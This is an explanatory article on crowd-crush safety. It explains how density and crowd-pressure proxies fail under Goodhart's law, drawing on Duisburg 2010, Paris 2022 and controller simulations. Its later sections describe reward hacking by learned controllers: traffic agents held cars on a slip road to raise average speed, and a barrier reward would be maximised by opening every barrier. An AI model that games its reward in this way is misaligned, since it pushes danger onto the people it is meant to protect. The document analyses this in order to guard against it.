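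In an extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Density has a similar problem, because a model fitted to ordinary crowds might treat a rise from 6.0 to 6.6 people per square metre as 10 per cent more danger. Oberhagemann thinks 6.6 is about the most that clothed Central Europeans can reach. At that point density can hardly rise further, but the load on people's chests can still multiply as more of them lean and push.

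An organiser who sets a limit of six people per square metre and admits as many people as it allows will keep the crowd close to this range. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems, notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour. Nobody has measured how sharply the load rises in a real crowd, but the flow at Mina fell to a third or less when the density rose above six.

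Causal failures occur when an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the hazard. Suppose a jostling crowd has six people per square metre and a velocity spread of 0.10 metres per second, which gives a crowd pressure of 0.06/s², three times the Mina threshold. Stewards ask everyone to stand still, and the spread halves. Crowd pressure falls to 0.015/s² and the alarm stops, but nobody has left, and people may be leaning on each other as heavily as before.

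Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention. The squeeze causes movement and the movement causes the reading, so staff who suppress the movement lower the reading without relieving the squeeze. Standing still may help to prevent falls, so asking people to do it isn't necessarily wrong. But crowd pressure is already unreliable in a motionless crowd, so it is a poor way to judge whether the request has worked. This failure follows from the formula, but nobody has documented it at a real event, so for now it is only plausible.

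Adversarial failures involve someone else with different goals. Suppose a city renews a venue's licence only if its monitor gives few alarms. In front of the stage, 320 people stand in a zone of 40 square metres, or eight per square metre. Behind them, 480 people stand in a zone of 160 square metres. If the organiser merges the two zones, the monitor shows 800 people in 200 square metres, or four per square metre, and the alarm stops although nobody has moved.

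The organiser could also average the readings over a longer time, raise the threshold or point a camera elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. They give no example involving crowds, so this kind of manipulation is also plausible rather than documented. It would be hard to prove, because honest organisers also raise thresholds that cause too many false alarms.

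### Displacement in Duisburg and Paris

By contrast, there is good evidence that crowd managers have relieved one place by overloading another, as happened repeatedly at the Love Parade in 2010. *Inside a Life-Threatening Crowd* (Sieben and Seyfried, 2023) summarises the sequence from the final report of Jürgen Gerlach, the court's expert. Visitors entered from the west or east, then went through a tunnel and up a ramp. The plans called for an opening at least 45 metres wide at the top of the ramp, but fences had narrowed it to 28 metres, and people began to back up there at about 14:15.

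| Time | Measure | Place it was meant to relieve | Where the crowd then grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between about 14:20 and 15:30 | Police redirect visitors from the western route to the eastern one | West entrance | East entrance |
| 15:55 | Both entrances close temporarily | Ramp | In front of the entrances, where fences threatened to give way |
| 16:35 | Staff abandon the west entrance and let everyone through | West entrance | West tunnel, which led to the ramp |

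By 16:40 the congestion at the west entrance had cleared, and a density monitor there would have indicated that the problem was solved. But people on the ramp had been at a standstill since about 16:24, when the last of three police cordons broke up and the arriving and departing streams blocked each other.

The cordons had the same weakness as the closed entrances. According to Helbing and Mukerji, the police expected the jam at the top of the ramp to clear within ten minutes. It didn't, and the police eventually couldn't hold the cordons against the growing number of people behind them. The cordons also blocked people who wanted to leave.

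Something similar happened at the Champions League final in Paris in 2022, although nobody died. ITV's *UEFA report details triggers of Champions League final chaos* (2023) puts about 15,000 fans near one ticket checkpoint more than two and a half hours before kick-off. The Irish Times' *Uefa review into Champions League final chaos finds Uefa had primary responsibility* (2023) reports that the checkpoint could not handle the crowd and that those in charge abandoned it at 19:45. Many people then reached the turnstiles, several of which stewards had closed. The review panel found that the risk of a fatal crush was highest at that moment.

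In both cities, as with the exit gate at Hillsborough, people made these decisions under pressure and without a full view of the site. No software was steering the crowd, so these cases document only displacement caused by human decisions.

### Two areas, one camera

A simple calculation shows how a controller could cause the same problem. Suppose 300 people a minute enter a street of 100 square metres for 20 minutes. They pass through a gate into a square of 400 square metres and leave by an exit that can take 200 people a minute. Only the square has a camera. Both areas start empty, and the calculation ignores walking times.

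If a is the arrival rate, g the rate through the gate and e the rate through the exit, the number of people changes at the rates

dN_street/dt = a − g,

dN_square/dt = g − e.

| What the controller does | Square, after 20 minutes (people per m²) | Street, after 20 minutes (people per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gate open | 5 | Almost 0 |
| Keeps the square at or below 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Minimises the higher of the two densities | 4 | 4 |
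| Does the same and opens a second exit for 50 people a minute | 2 | 2 |

With the gate open, the square gains 100 people a minute and reaches three per square metre after 12 minutes. A controller with a limit of three then lets in only as many people as leave. The surplus collects in the street, where density rises by one person per square metre every minute, four times as fast as it rose in the square. Twenty minutes after the gate opened, the camera still shows three people per square metre in the square, but density in the street has reached eight.

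A controller that only minimised density in the square would do even worse. It would never open the gate, so the square would stay empty, nobody would use the exit, and the street would reach eight people per square metre in 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

The true peak density in the street would probably be higher than the average. In the simulations of *A macroscopic pedestrian model with variable maximal density* (2024), people queue behind a closed gate, and density is highest next to it.

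Now suppose the street has a camera too, and the controller minimises the higher of the two densities. It lets 280 people a minute through the gate, and both areas reach four people per square metre. An operator who looked only at the square would think this controller was worse than the one with the limit of three. If one place is less safe than the other at the same density, designers can divide each density by the limit for that place before comparing them. With a limit of five in the square and two in a sloping street, the controller would aim for about 4.5 and 1.8.

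Adding the two equations shows why the exit also has to be part of the objective:

d(N_street + N_square)/dt = a − e.

The gate rate g has disappeared. As long as the exit is at full capacity, the gate only determines where people stand. After 20 minutes there are 2,000 people in the two areas, whatever gate rate the controller sets. Adding a second exit for 50 people a minute reduces this to 1,000, and both densities fall to two. Holding back 50 arrivals a minute at the railway station would have the same effect, but 1,000 people would be waiting there, so the station would need its own camera and limit.

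### Controllers in simulations

Mai, Duives and Hoogendoorn (2026), in *PedNStream*, simulate controllers that resemble those in this example. One narrows a gate by a fixed step when density exceeds a threshold. The other calculates

P = k_up − k_down,

where k_up is the density before the gate and k_down the density beyond it, and widens the gate when P is positive. In the two-area example, it would tend to even out the densities.

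Mai and colleagues placed seven gates around a busy part of a simulated Delft city centre. On one route, the threshold controller gave the highest average flow, and the other controller gave smoother movement and faster walking. Neither result shows how dense the queues at the gates became. In a smaller test network, they narrowed a gate to half a metre for 45 minutes, and the queue spread back into two more streets.

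Traffic engineers have the same problem when they hold cars outside a city centre. *Multi-gated perimeter flow control for monocentric cities* (2024) describes a controller that accounts for the queues outside the protected area and caps their length. A crowd controller could likewise treat the safe capacity of each waiting area as a hard limit.

In October 2026, Alolyan, Wang and Alonayzan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Crowd Flow Control Using Dynamic Barriers*, used machine learning to move barriers in a simulation based on a picture of a real crowd. Their program tries out positions and learns from a reward,

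r = −[λ_s R_stop + λ_v (1 − v̄ / v_max)],

where R_stop is the share of people who have stopped, v̄ is the average speed, v_max is the desired maximum speed, and the two weights λ_s and λ_v add up to 1. The formula contains neither density nor force.

| Barriers | Share of people stopped | People passing per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 0.104 | 4.60 |
| Learned layout | 0.072 | 5.10 |
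| All open | 0.035 | 5.45 |
| All closed | 0.642 | 1.99 |

The learned layout scores better than the original, but opening every barrier scores best. Alolyan and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat the purpose of the barriers, which is to regulate the flow. The reward does not include that purpose, so a program that optimised the reward more thoroughly might open every barrier. The learned layout already lets through about 30 more people a minute than the original. If the next area covered 100 square metres and these extra people could not leave it, its density would rise by 0.3 people per square metre every minute.

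A reward based on average speed can also favour holding a few people back permanently. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs to control some of the cars in simulated traffic, where cars from a slip road had to merge onto a motorway. The intended goal was short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Smaller models let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road because the many cars on the motorway could then drive faster. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same behaviour and notes that the stopped car also traps those behind it.

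The same arithmetic applies to pedestrians. If a gate stops ten of 100 people walking at 1 metre per second and the other 90 speed up to 1.2, the average speed rises from 1 to 1.08. Alolyan and colleagues' reward includes a penalty for stopping, but whether it offsets the higher average depends on the weights. With a maximum speed of 1.2 metres per second, letting everyone walk scores better if the weights are equal, but holding the ten people scores better if the stopping penalty has a weight of only 0.2.

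Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in traffic and other simulations, and five of them led to worse results on the real goal. One kind of flaw, which they call a scope error, occurs when a city measures speed only on its motorways and pushes congestion into local streets. The two-area example has the same flaw. In most of their cases, the flawed reward was strongly correlated with the real goal, so even if density closely tracked danger in past events, that would not show that a controller can safely minimise density.

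### Why a proxy can still be the right control target

A controller should not use contact force instead, because force often appears too late, even though it is the harm itself or very close to it. In the two-area example, the surplus of 100 people a minute is measurable within the first minute or two, long before anyone is squeezed. Once a dangerous load has built up, victims may have only a few minutes, and staff can usually reduce the load only by making room.

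A quantity can predict danger well without being a good control target, as with the number of people climbing fences. Staff must be able to change a control target in time, and changing it must reduce the hazard.

Density and inflow can meet both conditions. When people have enough room not to touch, pushes cannot pass from body to body, so keeping density that low removes a cause of crushing, not just a sign of it. Helbing and colleagues suggest using phone apps to warn visitors before the crowd reaches a critical density.

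This defence of density only works if the controller covers every place where people can end up. In Duisburg, reducing density at the west entrance was a sensible aim, but it went wrong because the people who left the entrance had nowhere safe to go. Low density also doesn't prevent every accident, since people can still fall on stairs or in a rush.

### Combining indicators

A monitor can use several indicators that fail for different reasons. A camera may undercount people under umbrellas, an entrance counter may drift, and a barrier sensor may miss people a few metres away, but these faults are unlikely to occur together. Suppose each of three indicators misses 10 per cent of dangerous episodes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

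| Alarm sounds when | Dangerous episodes missed | Safe episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One particular indicator is high | 10% | 1% |
| Any of the three is high | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| At least two are high | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three are high | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

An operator might pause entry at a distant gate when any one indicator appears, but wait for two before evacuating a venue. An operator who waited for all three would miss more than a quarter of dangerous episodes.

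Using several indicators helps much less if they share a weakness. Density, crowd pressure and oscillation may all be measured with the same camera. If rain on the lens disables all three in 5 per cent of dangerous episodes, an alarm that any one of them can trigger will still miss at least 5 per cent of those episodes.

A single score that combines several indicators is still subject to Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant note that multiple metrics follow similar dynamics. A controller may also have to trade one indicator off against another, as with wall pressure and individual loads in *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress*. It is safer to leave at least one indicator out of the objective. If the objective uses density and inflow, for example, staff can use barrier loads and distress reports to check whether lower density has made people safer.

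### Limiting arrivals

Limiting arrivals reduces the total number of people in danger, which an inner gate cannot do. But it works well only if the people waiting have space and know what is happening. According to Helbing and Mukerji, many visitors in Duisburg waited for hours, probably with little food or water and few toilets. If people waiting lose patience and push, limiting arrivals can itself cause a crush.

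It is better to stop people before they set out. In Duisburg, police cars began announcing in the city that the festival was full at about 16:40, a quarter of an hour after the ramp had come to a standstill. At the reorganised Hajj, planners scheduled arrivals and rerouted people when a path neared capacity. The authorities also shared one control tower, which should make it easier to notice when relieving one route overloads another.

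Phone apps can help redirect visitors, but they cover only part of the crowd. At the Züri Fäscht, a festival in Zurich with up to two million visits over three days in 2013, 56,000 people downloaded the app and 28,000 agreed to share their location. Staff who use such data to send people to a quieter area still need a reliable count of the people there, because many of those who arrive will not be using the app.

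### Distress reports and the power to stop entry

In Duisburg, people waiting to get in complained of difficulty breathing as early as 13:40 and asked staff to open the emergency exits, but nobody did. Sieben and Seyfried analysed 136 statements by people who were later caught on the ramp and found 61 mentions of breathing problems and 60 of fainting. A density reading would not have recorded these symptoms or the requests to open the exits.

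Such reports are useful only if someone is willing to act on them even when the screen shows acceptable values. Organisers also should not be judged by how few reports they receive, because that would give them a reason to make reporting difficult.

Someone must have the authority to stop entry without waiting for several organisations to agree. Helbing and Mukerji's timeline shows how long this can take:

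- **15:16:** the crowd manager asks the police for support, during a change of shifts.
- **About 15:30:** the responsible officer arrives.
- **15:40:** they have agreed on a plan, which other officers soon change.
- **15:50:** the first cordon forms, 34 minutes after the request.
- **About 16:48:** someone orders a complete stop to the inflow, and staff carry out the order within minutes.

People had already fallen by the time of the last order. In Paris, the police commander was responsible for deciding whether to delay kick-off, in liaison with the safety units of the French football association and UEFA, European football's governing body. The review found that UEFA's president made the decision instead, in a stairwell of the VIP area.

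Putting people in charge does not by itself stop the danger from moving elsewhere, since people made all the decisions in Duisburg. The person who stops entry also needs to see the queue outside and have a plan for it. Closing a gate far from the crowd is usually safer than closing the last gate, because people at the farther gate still have room to turn round.

### Auditing against outcomes

An audit can show whether a controller has made people safer or only improved its own readings. Auditors should compare the alarms with stewards' and medics' records, including those from the streets outside the monitored area. If injuries fall by 10 inside but rise by 15 in the queue, the system has failed, even if its density readings are perfect.

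To detect gaming, auditors need the original video and a record of every change to zones, averaging times and thresholds. They can then recalculate the readings with the old settings. In the merged-zones example, this would restore the reading of eight people per square metre at the front of the stage. It would also show when an organiser had a good reason for a change.

This requires keeping the records long enough. UEFA (2023) published the Paris review nearly nine months after the match, and the panel had to rely largely on interviews and other testimony. The stadium's video system had automatically deleted its recordings because none of the authorities had asked to keep them.

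Auditors should also examine events at which nobody died. Everyone the Paris panel interviewed from the responsible organisations agreed that the match had been a near miss, but auditors who counted only deaths would have recorded it as safe.
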